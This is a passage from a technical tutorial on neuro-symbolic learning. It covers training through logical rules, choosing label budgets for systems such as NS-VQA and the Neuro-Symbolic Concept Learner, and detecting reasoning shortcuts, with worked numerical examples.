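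In the worked example, the program selects "3 and 5" (probability 0.42) over "5 and 3" (0.12). The loss on this *pseudo-label* is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 = 0.87. The derivatives are −0.30 for "3" in image 1 and −0.40 for "5" in image 2, compared with −0.08 and −0.18 for the exact sum. The updates are larger because the method treats a reading with a 78% chance of being right as certain. If the selection is wrong, the network learns the wrong digits, and the program becomes more likely to select them in the next round.

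In exchange, the reasoner does not have to be differentiable. It can be any program that can work backwards from an answer to the concepts that could have produced it, and the rules keep their exact meaning.

The choice of candidate does not always matter much. *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2023) compared four strategies on small logic tasks with handwritten symbols: using a random candidate, the most probable one, the one closest to the network's prediction, or an average over all candidates. All four exceeded 98% accuracy, but the paper's theory had predicted success on these tasks. A more general safeguard is to start with a network that is already fairly accurate. *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) applies the standard procedure to gene data, training the network first on labelled examples and then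 on revised predictions for unlabelled ones.

The program can also keep all the candidates and weight each by its probability. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) shows that the updates in this soft version follow the gradient of semantic loss. In the digit case, the soft labels are 78% and 22%, from the exact sum. Training on the hard pseudo-label is a cruder form of the same update, and its main advantage is that the program has only one assignment to learn from.

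### REINFORCE: learning from whether the answer was right

Sometimes the program that produces the answer has no gradient and cannot run backwards either. It might be a simulator, or NS-VQA's program executor. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, needs only to run such a program forwards. It draws a sample from the network's output probabilities, runs the program on it and computes a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then changes the parameters in the direction that makes the sample more probable, multiplied by the reward:

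update ∝ reward × gradient of log p(sampled c | x).

The worked case has four possible samples. "3 and 5" comes up 42% of the time and "5 and 3" comes up 12% of the time, and both receive a reward. The pairs "3 and 3" and "5 and 5" give sums of 6 and 10 and receive none. A sample of "3 and 5" pushes the score for "3" in image 1 up by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, while "5 and 3" pushes it down by 0.7. The average update is 0.42 × 0.3 − 0.12 × 0.7 = 0.042, which equals the gradient of p(8) with respect to that score. REINFORCE is therefore right on average, but single updates are often much too large or point the wrong way, and 46% of the samples produce no update. A common improvement is to subtract the average reward from each reward. This leaves the expected update unchanged, usually makes individual updates less noisy, and means that wrong samples push the network away from their digits.

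The bigger difficulty is getting any reward at all. An untrained digit reader guesses two digits that sum to 8 about 9% of the time, which is enough to start learning. But a question parser that picks eight steps at random from 40 functions can produce about 6.6 trillion programs, few of which are right. Yi and colleagues therefore trained NS-VQA's question parser on a small number of program labels first, then continued with REINFORCE using only the answers.

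The table compares one update under each method. A "push" is how much the method raises a digit's raw score, before the learning rate scales it.

| Method | Value for the label "8" | Loss | Push towards "3" in image 1 | Push towards "5" in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum or semantic loss | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Fuzzy logic with products | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Abductive learning, one pseudo-label | 0.42 (selected pair) | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
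| REINFORCE, on average | 0.54 (expected reward) | – | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The learning rate scales a method's gradients equally for every example, so adjusting it cannot change the balance between examples. The exact sum divides each example's gradient by the probability the network gives the correct answer, so examples that the network gets badly wrong count for more. REINFORCE does not divide by this probability, so those examples have little effect until the network starts to get them right by chance.

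### Where training gets stuck

A local optimum is a setting of the parameters that no small change can improve, although a better setting exists elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues judge Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning to be more prone to local optima than the probabilistic methods, and Naik and colleagues trace the problem in abductive learning to its search for candidates. *Logic Tensor Networks* reports that about one run in five on digit addition got stuck at the start, so it averages only the ten best of fifteen runs. Its accuracy of 98.0% with 30,000 sums looks slightly better than DeepProbLog's 97.2%, but the DeepProbLog figure comes from the earlier paper, which did not select runs this way.

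Training can fail even when the system computes exact probabilities. Manhaeve and colleagues trained two networks on images of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". In 56 of 100 runs, the networks did not find a working solution.

In the digit example, a small initial preference can become permanent. To move gradually from "3 and 5" to "5 and 3", the network must pass through a point where image 1 is equally likely to be either digit. At that point p(8) is 0.5, whatever probabilities image 2 has for 3 and 5. But p(8) is already 0.54 and every small training step raises it, so the network can't reach that point. Training on this pair alone would therefore settle on "3 and 5" even if that were wrong.

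Gao and Jiang prove a general version of this for concepts with two values. Once the joint probability that all the training answers are correct exceeds one half, further training cannot change the concept labels, even if they are wrong. The proof assumes that only the last layer of the network learns, that each training step is sufficiently small and uses all the data, and that any two compatible labellings differ in at least two places. With thousands of examples, the joint probability exceeds one half only when nearly every answer is close to certain, so training can still correct the labels early on.

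A network can also learn the wrong labels when only one labelling fits the data. Gao and Jiang trained classifiers on pairs of photographs of birds and cats, labelled with the number of cats. A count of 0 or 2 reveals both labels, while a count of 1 allows either order. Each image appeared in one revealing pair and eight ambiguous ones, so only the correct labels fit all the counts. When the ambiguous pairs carried 98% of the weight in the loss, 25 of 96 runs ended with every bird labelled a cat and every cat a bird. Each ambiguous pair had reinforced whichever order the network already favoured, and the revealing pairs had too little weight to reverse it. At 90%, roughly the share the ambiguous pairs would have if every pair were weighted equally, all 96 runs succeeded. The failure therefore required giving the ambiguous pairs disproportionate weight, but it shows why extra weight on unambiguous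 examples can help.

Another remedy is to remove candidates before training. Naik and colleagues assume that two images with very similar internal representations show the same digit. If the first image in a pair with sum 8 closely resembles one from a pair with sum 2, that first image must show 0, 1 or 2, and the nine candidate pairs shrink to three. A false match could rule out every candidate, so their program, CLIPPER, accepts only sets of matches that leave each example at least one candidate. Across 16 benchmarks, CLIPPER raised Scallop's accuracy by up to 48% and that of another system, DOLPHIN, by up to 53%.

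### What the rules guarantee on new inputs

A penalty such as semantic loss is an average over the training inputs. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs on those inputs mostly satisfy the rules. The network uses the same parameters on a new image, but no step computes the penalty or corrects the output. The network can therefore break the rules on new inputs even if the penalty on the training data is exactly zero.

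Xu and colleagues measured how often trained networks followed the rules. In one task, a network had to output the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. Semantic loss raised the share of test outputs that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. In another task, a network had to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. Semantic loss raised the share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%. Even so, about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rules. The networks were deliberately simple, so a stronger one would probably do better, but it still wouldn't be guaranteed to follow the rules.

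DeepProbLog applies its rules to every new input. An answer that contradicts the rules has probability zero, so the system cannot return it. Sinha and colleagues describe other ways to enforce rules at this stage. DomiKnowS can use an optimization solver to find the highest-scoring combination of outputs that satisfies all the constraints, and CCN+ adds a final layer that changes a network's outputs to comply with them. Logic Tensor Networks gives a weaker guarantee. It takes the most likely concepts and then finds the answer that best fits the rules, but if the concepts themselves break a rule, no answer can fix that.

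The system enforces the rules only in the step from concepts to answers. In the driving task, suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. The probability of stopping is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the network misses the red light and gives it 0.1, the probability of stopping falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the car drives on. The designer can therefore guarantee that the car stops whenever the network detects a red light, but not that the network detects every red light.

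Rules can expose a misreading only if it makes the concepts inconsistent with one another. A rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once would catch some errors. In digit addition, no misreading creates an inconsistency, because every pair of digits has a valid sum. Abductive learning can also revise inconsistent concepts at test time, but the revised concepts can still be wrong even though they satisfy the rules. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (2024) points out that the usual method has to try many sets of positions to revise and query the rules for each.

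### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what the finished system must guarantee and what the reasoner can compute.

1. Decide whether the system may ever return an answer that breaks the rules. If not, keep the rules in the finished system, as a reasoner, an output layer or a solver. If occasional violations are acceptable, semantic loss is a good option, and it leaves a smaller system because the circuit is no longer needed after training.
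2. Use the exact sum if the computer can handle all the assignments that yield each answer. It preserves the meaning of the rules and makes use of every candidate. If some concepts have labels as well, DomiKnowS lets the programmer define a separate loss for each concept.
3. If the sum is too large and the rules are logical formulas, consider fuzzy logic with product operators. Before training, compute the formula's value for several correct, incorrect and random outputs. If it hardly changes, rewrite the formula.
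4. If the reasoner has no gradient but can list the concepts compatible with an answer, use abductive learning. Start from a network that is already better than chance, and weight the candidates instead of selecting one if the list is short.
5. If the program can only run forwards, use REINFORCE. First estimate how often an untrained network would earn a reward. If it almost never would, provide some concept or program labels to start with.
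6. Train from several random starts and report every run, including the failures. Poor accuracy on the training answers reveals a stuck run. High accuracy can still hide wrong concepts, so compare a sample of the concept outputs with labels made by a person.

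## Deciding what to label, and how much

Training through the rules reduces the need for labels but does not remove it, and some labels take far more work to produce than others. To fully label the six-object CLEVR scene from the NS-VQA example, an annotator would outline each object, record 24 attribute values (a colour, size, shape and material for each) and give every object's position. Labelling the question about the gray ball would take an eight-step program, while labelling its answer would take only the word "rubber".

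A label budget counts all the object boxes or outlines, concept labels, program labels and answer labels in the training set. It should also count the data used to train any pretrained part, because someone had to collect that data and often label it. A headline figure may cover only one of these items, so a system that needs few labels of one kind can still need many of another.

### NS-VQA: few programs, many object labels

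In 2018 Yi and colleagues first trained NS-VQA's question parser on varying numbers of program labels. They then trained it further with REINFORCE, using the answers to all of CLEVR's roughly 700,000 training questions.

| Program labels | Labels per question family | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 74.4% |
| 180 | 2 | 89.5% |
| 270 | 3 | 99.8% |

Several earlier systems had used all 700,000 program labels, so 270 was a large reduction. With only 90 labels, the system got 53.7% of number comparisons right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A wrong program for a yes-or-no question still earns a reward about half the time, so rewards alone barely distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

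The 270 programs came evenly from CLEVR's 90 question families. Someone starting on a new subject would have no list of families. If all families were equally common, a random draw of 270 questions would miss four or five of them on average, so a system might need more labels.

Program labels can also replace answer labels. NS-VQA reached the same 99.8% with 9,000 questions that all had programs. That is about 8,700 more programs and 690,000 fewer answers than the first recipe used. Of these two options, the second is cheaper if one program costs less than about 80 answers.

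Extra program labels did not help on questions written by people. On CLEVR-Humans, a set of freely worded questions about CLEVR images, NS-VQA scored 67.8% with 500 program labels and 67.0% with 18,000. The labels were for CLEVR's template questions, so adding more probably did little to help the parser handle the way people phrase questions.

NS-VQA needs the most labels for its scene parser, which is trained on 4,000 images with an outline, four attributes and a position for every object. At an average of six or seven objects per image, that comes to roughly 26,000 outlines and over 100,000 attribute values. The rendering program supplied all of these labels, so Yi and colleagues did not have to pay annotators.

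### The Concept Learner: soft lists of objects

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) trained a system without concept labels or program labels. It learns what "red" and "cube" look like from images, questions and answers.

NS-VQA could not do this because its table holds definite values. A small change in the network leaves the entry "red" as it is, so no training signal can pass from the answer back to the image. The Concept Learner keeps probabilities throughout. It replaces NS-VQA's list of objects with a soft mask, which gives each object in the scene a probability of being on the list.

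Suppose a scene has two objects, the question is "What colour is the cube?" and the answer label is "red". The network gives object 1 a 0.8 probability of being a cube and object 2 a 0.2 probability.

1. `filter[cube]` returns the mask (0.8, 0.2).
2. `unique` must settle on one object. It turns each probability into odds, 4 and 0.25, and scales them to add up to 1. The weights are now 0.94 and 0.06.
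3. `query[colour]` averages the objects' colour probabilities with these weights. If object 1 is red with probability 0.6 and object 2 with probability 0.1, the answer "red" gets 0.94 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.57.

This one answer label trains two concepts. Raising the probability of either "red" or "cube" for object 1 makes the right answer, "red", more probable. For example, raising "cube" from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the answer's probability to 0.59. A filter passes on less of the training signal. It takes the minimum of the incoming mask and the new concept's probability, so each object's gradient reaches only one of the two, as with the Gödel operators.

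A small network for each attribute turns an object's features into a vector. Each concept is also a learned vector, and its probability is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. A new colour therefore needs only one new vector. Mao and colleagues trained the system on scenes without purple objects, then on 100 images that contained some. It answered 93.9% of questions about such scenes correctly, about five points more than two other neural models, though all three used a question parser already trained on the full dataset.

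### Learning programs without program labels

Mao and colleagues trained the Concept Learner's question parser with REINFORCE, as in NS-VQA. They used a curriculum of increasingly difficult lessons instead of the program labels that NS-VQA's parser first trained on.

The questions in Lesson 1 are about single objects, such as the shape of the red object, in scenes of no more than three objects. Lesson 2 adds relations, such as "left of". Lesson 3 uses the full range of CLEVR questions, and the scenes grow to ten objects along the way. Starting small keeps the number of possible programs low, so guesses succeed often enough to be useful. Once the system recognizes basic concepts, it can use them to work out what longer questions mean.

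In lesson 3 the system also holds the concepts fixed for a time and searches all valid programs for those that give the right answer. Some do so by accident, because "the red thing left of the sphere" and "the red thing left of the cube" may be the same object in one scene. These wrong programs fail in other scenes, so the method weights each program by the parser's current confidence in it, and the wrong ones gradually lose influence.

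The curriculum is essential. When Mao and colleagues used scenes of all sizes from the start, the learned concepts were no better than random guessing, even with the easiest questions. When they mixed easy and hard questions, joint training did not converge.

### What the savings amount to

The Concept Learner trained on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of CLEVR's training set, and answered 98.9% of questions correctly. The table compares it with MAC and with TbD, a neural system that also uses program labels.

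| System | All training images | 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC with object outlines | 98.7% | 68.4% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| TbD with object outlines | 99.0% | 55.0% |

With all the data, the three systems are practically tied, so the symbolic design reduces the data needed without adding much accuracy. Mao and colleagues attribute this reduction to the hand-written executor. It handles counting and comparing, which MAC and TbD have to learn from examples, so the Concept Learner has to learn only the concepts and how to read the questions. The reduction does not come just from knowing where the objects are, because adding object outlines raised MAC's and TbD's scores by only about a point.

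Its budget still has several entries.

| Item | NS-VQA | Concept Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Object locations | 4,000 images with outlines | 4,000 images with boxes |
| Concept labels | every object in those images | none |
| Program labels | 270 | none |
| Answer labels | about 700,000 | 100,000 |
| Written by hand | program language and executor | program language, executor and list of concept words |

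The 10% does not include the 4,000 images with bounding boxes that trained the object detector. Counting them nearly doubles the number of images. The network that describes each object was also pretrained on ImageNet, but without this pretraining, accuracy fell only to 98.2%.

The list of concept words matters more because hand-coded rules mark "red" as a property and "right" as a relation before the parser sees the question, so the parser never has to learn which words name concepts. Mao and colleagues also sorted questions into lessons by the length of the underlying program, which is available in CLEVR because a program generated its questions. The system used no program labels directly, but its curriculum depended on knowing how long the programs were.

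Concept labels can even do harm if they are attached to the wrong objects. In Minecraft scenes, where objects often hide one another, the Concept Learner scored 93.3% and NS-VQA 87.7%. NS-VQA's training matched each detected box to a labelled object, but many boxes were badly placed, so the network learned from wrong labels. The Concept Learner learned only from the answers, which were correct.

### Photographs

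Mao and colleagues also tried their Concept Learner on VQS, a set of photographs and questions for which people had marked the image regions needed for each answer. After training on 63,509 photographs, it was only about as accurate as MAC and a simple baseline that scores each candidate answer from image features and the question's words.

Most of what had made CLEVR easy to label was missing. There was no rendering program to supply boxes, so Mao and colleagues used a detector already trained on MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. There was also no complete list of concept words or grammar for the questions, so they used an existing language parser to produce the programs. The open-ended vocabulary left fewer examples of each concept. The system still produced a readable trace, which showed that it had reached one correct answer for the wrong reason, by picking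 out a dish when the question was about a cake.

GQA, a larger test on photographs, has 22 million questions about 130,000 images, or about 170 per image. A program generated the questions from *scene graphs*, which list the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. Once a scene graph exists, generating questions, programs and answers takes almost no extra work. The labelling effort goes into the scene graphs themselves, which depend on human annotators because a photograph doesn't come with a record of its contents. This work grows quickly with the number of objects, because ten objects have 90 ordered pairs that could be related and thirty have 870.

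Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, measured how much accuracy depends on getting the scene right. They wrote a reasoner with no trainable parameters and gave it the correct program for each question. Given the correct scene graph too, it answered 96% of GQA's validation questions. They inspected the remaining 4% by hand and found that almost all involved mistakes in the scene graphs or programs. When a network had to recognize the concepts from the output of a standard object detector, accuracy was 51.9%. The two figures come from different parts of GQA, but that can hardly explain a 44-point gap.

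Parsing the questions was a minor problem by comparison. When a trained parser replaced the correct programs, accuracy fell only from 51.9% to 51.5%. Better program labels could therefore have raised this system's accuracy by less than half a point, while better concepts could have raised it far more.

LXMERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of images and text, reached 61.1% with the same detector output. It correctly answered 38% of the questions that the logical system got wrong despite having correct programs. Some of these successes probably came from knowing which answers are common, but they show that a wrong concept hurts a strict reasoner more than a network that can use other clues. Detectors have improved since 2020, so the size of the gap is out of date.

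To plan a labeling budget, a designer can label a few hundred test examples completely, then replace one component's output at a time with the correct values. The component whose replacement raises accuracy the most is the one that needs more labels.

### Cheaper ways to mark objects

Outlining an object pixel by pixel takes much longer than drawing a box around it. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) describes how to train an outlining network from boxes by turning each box into a logical formula. If a box fits tightly, each of its rows and columns must contain at least one pixel of the object. Everything outside the boxes must be background. Semantic loss then trains the network to satisfy these formulas.

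Outlining an object inside a box of 100 by 50 pixels labels all 5,000 pixels. Drawing only the box takes two corner marks, but it gives 150 weaker constraints, one for each row and column, which must contain at least one pixel of the object. Many wrong outlines also satisfy these constraints, such as a cross that touches all four sides, so the network has to rely on what it learns from other images to find the true shape. Pretrained models can also draw and name the boxes, as in *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration* (2026).

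### Finding objects from one label per image

The digit example gives the network two separate images, so it never has to find the digits. Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, don't separate the digits in advance. In their main test, one image shows up to three digits in unknown places, and the only label is their sum.

The DeepObjectLog system divides the image among a fixed number of *slots*, vectors that should each describe one object. For every slot, a network estimates the probability that it holds an object and, if it does, the probability of each digit. ProbLog then adds up the probabilities of all combinations that give the labelled sum.

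Suppose there are two slots, the only digits are 0 and 1, and the label is 1. Slot 1 holds an object with probability 0.9, which is a 1 with probability 0.8, so it contributes a 1 to the sum with probability 0.72. Slot 2 has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 and contributes a 1 with probability 0.15. The sum is 1 if exactly one of them contributes:

0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.65.

Raising the chance that slot 2 holds an object would lower this value, so training pushes slot 2 towards being empty. It also pushes slot 1 towards holding an object that reads "1". The sum is the same whether a slot is empty or holds a 0. To tell these apart, the system is also trained to redraw the image from its slots, and it can't redraw a visible 0 without giving it a slot.

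Colamonaco and colleagues trained the system on 30,000 such images, which covered three quarters of the possible digit combinations. It got 94.3% of sums right on those combinations and 90.0% on the remaining ones. A version with the same logic but no slots got 90.7% on the familiar combinations but 35.8% on the new ones. The best purely neural system trained on the task reached 52.3% on the new combinations, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a pretrained vision-language model with no training on the task, reached 59.9%.

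DeepObjectLog was less reliable at reading the digits than at getting their sum. It identified everything in the image correctly in 65.5% of the new cases, so in about a quarter of the new cases it got the right sum with at least one wrong reading. Accuracy fell with more objects, to 69.7% for four digits and 44.1% for five. A designer also has to set the number of slots in advance.

On COCOLogic, a set of photographs sorted into ten classes by rules about the objects in them, DeepObjectLog used a pretrained image network and learned some of the object concepts without object labels, which the neural baseline could not do. The two models classified the photographs with about the same accuracy, a result similar to the Concept Learner's on VQS.

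### One labelled example per concept

Answer labels can leave it unclear which concept is which, but a few concept labels may resolve this. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) give the system one labelled example of each concept, such as one image of each digit from 0 to 9. A network turns each example into a vector called a *prototype*. It also turns each new image into a vector, and the closer that vector is to the prototype for 4, the higher the probability that the image shows a 4.

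They tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition whose training pairs allow wrong readings of the digits. DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits, which drops when a system misses cases or raises false alarms, rose from 4% to 96%. On Kand-Logic, where the system must recognize the shapes and colours of simple figures, the F1 score rose from 25% to 94%.

A few labels can help so much because the network does most of the sorting without them. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's analysis assumes that all images of a concept end up closest to one prototype, though that prototype may have the wrong name. One labelled example then gives the whole group the right name. The assumption is plausible for handwritten digits, since images of the same digit look alike, but less plausible for a concept such as "obstacle", which covers things that look very different from one another.

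The method can handle some concepts without examples, as long as at least two concepts in each group of alternatives have one. It places the missing prototypes at random around the average of the known ones, then uses the rules to adjust their positions.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a precomputed list of concept assignments that satisfy the rules. For two digits that add to 10, the list has nine pairs. The system, Soft-PNet, weights each pair by how well it matches the prototypes and trains the network on the weighted result. The programmer does not have to design a new loss for each task.

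Soft-PNet correctly identified 96% of digits on MNIST-EvenOdd and 99% in small Sudoku grids, compared with 27% and 32% for an earlier method that searches such assignments without prototypes. The earlier method had no labelled examples to guide its search, so the difference reflects the labels as much as the algorithm. Galván-López and colleagues report that Soft-PNet was about as accurate as a prototype method with the same labels and took up to 50% less time per pass through the training data.

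### How many images to label

When one example per concept is too few, a designer can label a share of the images and let the network learn from the rest without labels. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, measured how accuracy depends on that share. Their network, SlotVAE, also divides an image into slots. It learns from every image by reconstructing it, and from the labelled ones by predicting each object's attributes. The table gives its accuracy on CLEVR.

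| Labelled images | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (1%) | 71.4% | 21.8% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| 3,500 (5%) | 80.8% | 44.5% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| 10,500 (15%) | 84.1% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| 52,500 (75%) | 89.4% | 89.2% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| 70,000 (100%) | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that structural properties such as shape and size need fewer labels than surface properties such as colour. Part of the difference comes from the number of options, since a random guess is right half the time for size and one time in eight for colour. The network also learned material from few labels, even though material is a surface property.

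The Concept Learner identified all of these attributes with about 99% accuracy without any concept labels. It had 100,000 answers and a detector trained on boxes, whereas SlotVAE had to find the objects itself. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that on CLEVR, drawing boxes for 4,000 images may be a better use of a labeling budget than labeling attributes for 70,000.

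The accuracy needed depends on the rules. Tiwari and colleagues passed SlotVAE's concepts to Popper, the rule learner, to find the rule behind a set of labelled scenes. Popper found "contains a yellow sphere" with only 1% of the images labelled. It failed to find "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere" at 1% and needed about 25%. It could not learn "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" at 25%, but could at 75%.

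Small errors add up when a rule depends on many concepts. The rule about two spheres depends on six attribute values. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all six right would be about 2% with 1% of the images labelled, 45% with 25% labelled and 71% with all labelled.

More labels do not help when the reasoner cannot learn the rule. Popper could not learn "exactly two metal objects" even from perfect concepts, while a decision tree, a simple learner that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, learned it without error.

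Tiwari and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, where a label requires a medical diagnosis. They trained SlotVAE on one collection and used it to classify lesions from another as malignant or benign. With 1% of the labels, it was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. This is weak evidence that SlotVAE learned good concepts. On the original collection it scored 65.7% to DINOv2's 81.5%, and DINOv2 led on the new collection at every higher level of labelling. When other learners tried to recover the rule "is malignant" from the concepts SlotVAE learned with 1% of the labels, their F1 scores were below 0.2 out of 1.

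The rule "melanoma on the back" was harder still, because it needs both the diagnosis and the place on the body. SlotVAE identified the place less than half the time, even with 75% of the images labelled. Only one network's concepts supported this rule well, with F1 scores of about 0.9. That network had no slots and described the whole image at once, and it needed 75% of the images to be labelled.

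## Checking that the network has learned the intended symbols

A neural-symbolic system can answer every training example correctly while its network misreads the concepts. In their survey of the problem, Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with just two examples of digit addition. One pairs a 4 with a 5 and has the label 9, and the other pairs a 3 with a 2 and has the label 5. The network fits both labels if it reads every digit correctly, but also if it reads them like this:

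| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The sums come out as 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong grounding that still gives correct answers on the training data.

Many other readings also fit. The network can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9 if its reading of the 5 keeps the sum at 9, and it can read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5 if its reading of the 2 keeps the sum at 5. That makes 60 readings, 59 of them wrong, and thousands more images of the same two pairs would not rule out any of them. Adding two new pairs would leave only the correct reading. If 5 + 5 = 10, the network has to read a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4. If 5 + 3 = 8, it has to read a 3 as 3, and therefore a 2 as 2.

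For the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", extra examples labelled only with the correct action cannot show whether the network has learned the intended symbols. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa still gives the right answer when the image contains either, both or neither. The confusion therefore does not increase the training loss, even if the training set covers every combination.

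Mistaking pedestrians for red lights does no harm as long as the car only has to stop for both, but it can cause problems when someone uses the concepts for anything else. The car may report that it stopped for a red light when a child was crossing. If engineers move the network to an ambulance, which is allowed to pass a red light in an emergency when nobody is in the road, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians. Even a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would only cover whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian.

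### When answer labels are enough

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derived a way to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be a true combination of concept values, and α(g) the combination that the network outputs for it. A reading α fits the training data if

rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every combination g in the training data.

Only one of the readings that fit the rules and training data is intended, and the rest are shortcuts. The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, which combinations occur in training, and which readings the network can learn. Extra terms in the loss can rule out some of the remaining shortcuts.

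Suppose the network looks at the whole input at once and can learn any mapping from inputs to symbols. If M combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, the network can read each of them as any of the M and still answer correctly, which gives M^M possible readings for that answer. Three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop", so 3³ = 27 readings of the driving scenes give the right answers. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, so that sum alone allows 9⁹ readings, or about 387 million.

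With unlimited answer labels, such a flexible network can be limited to the right reading if and only if every combination of concepts has its own answer. For example, if two true-or-false concepts count as 1 or 0, the rule "twice the first plus the second" gives 0, 1, 2 or 3, so you can work out both concepts from the answer. Few useful rules are like this, because a rule is usually meant to reduce many situations to a few answers.

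The alternative is to restrict the network until only one reading fits. The survey gives the conditions under which this is sufficient. The input must determine the concepts, and the concepts must determine the answer. The reasoner must also become less certain of its answer when the network splits its probability between combinations of concepts that give different answers. DeepProbLog and semantic loss meet this last condition, but whether fuzzy logic does depends on its operators. If these conditions hold and no shortcut fits, any network that reaches the best possible loss on unlimited data has learned the intended concepts.

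A simple restriction is to make one network read each object separately. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on digit addition, with all 100 pairs of digits in the training set, and kept only models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. None of the models that read each image separately had learned a shortcut, but when the network saw both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models had, as had 82.9% of those trained with semantic loss and all the Logic Tensor Networks.

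### Which rules a network can learn from answers

For networks that read each input separately, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, found a test that needs only the rule. Suppose each answer depends on k inputs. The rule is *k-unambiguous* if k copies of one value never give the same answer as k copies of another:

rule(c, c, …, c) ≠ rule(c′, c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

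Addition passes because the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. XOR, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal, fails because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will get every XOR answer right, however many examples it sees. XOR on three bits, which returns 1 for an odd number of 1s, passes because three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1.

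Identical copies matter because, in the extreme case, the training data contain only one image, repeated k times. If the network misreads that image, it misreads every copy in the same way, and training can't correct the error if the rule still gives the same answer. A rule that fails the test therefore can't be learned from some distributions of images.

Wang and colleagues also proved the converse, that passing the test is enough, provided that the inputs in each example are drawn independently from one distribution. Addition passes the test, but the two sums at the start of this section don't meet this condition, because the 4 appeared only with the 5 and the 2 only with the 3. Independent draws of the same four digits would eventually have produced 5 + 5 and 5 + 3.

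### How many examples are enough

Let ε be the share of inputs that the finished network may misread, and v the number of values a concept can take. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the number of examples that Wang and colleagues prove sufficient grows as

v^(2k−2) / ε^k.

The exponent k comes from the worst case, in which the answer changes only if the network misreads all k inputs. If it misreads each input with probability ε, it misreads all of them with probability ε^k. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the bound by 4 for two inputs and by 1,024 for ten.

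This many labels are enough for any k-unambiguous rule, but a particular rule may need far fewer. When the rule is addition, changing any one digit changes the sum, so misreading a single digit always gives a wrong sum. For rules with this property, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the labels needed that grows only as 1/ε. At an error of 1%, the factor that depends on ε falls from 10,000 to 100 for two digits, and from 10²⁰ to 100 for ten.

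For other rules, the slow rate can actually occur. Suppose the answer is the larger of two digits, and 1% of the images show a 0 while the rest show a 9. A network that reads 0 as 1 gives a wrong answer only when both images show a 0, about once in 10,000 pairs. If the answer were the sum, the same network would be wrong about once in 50 pairs.

Both bounds assume that training finds a network that fits every training answer, but training can get stuck before that. They also apply only to networks that process each input separately, and nobody has yet extended them to more flexible networks.

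### Looking for shortcuts

High accuracy on the answers is no evidence against a shortcut, in which the network reaches the right answers with the wrong symbols. This holds even on new test data of the same kind. The check that takes the least computation is to count, before training, the different ways of assigning symbols to the inputs that would give the right answers.

MNIST-EvenOdd, the version of digit addition on which prototypes did so well, is small enough to count by hand. Its training set has 16 of the 100 possible pairs, namely these eight sums in both orders:

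| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

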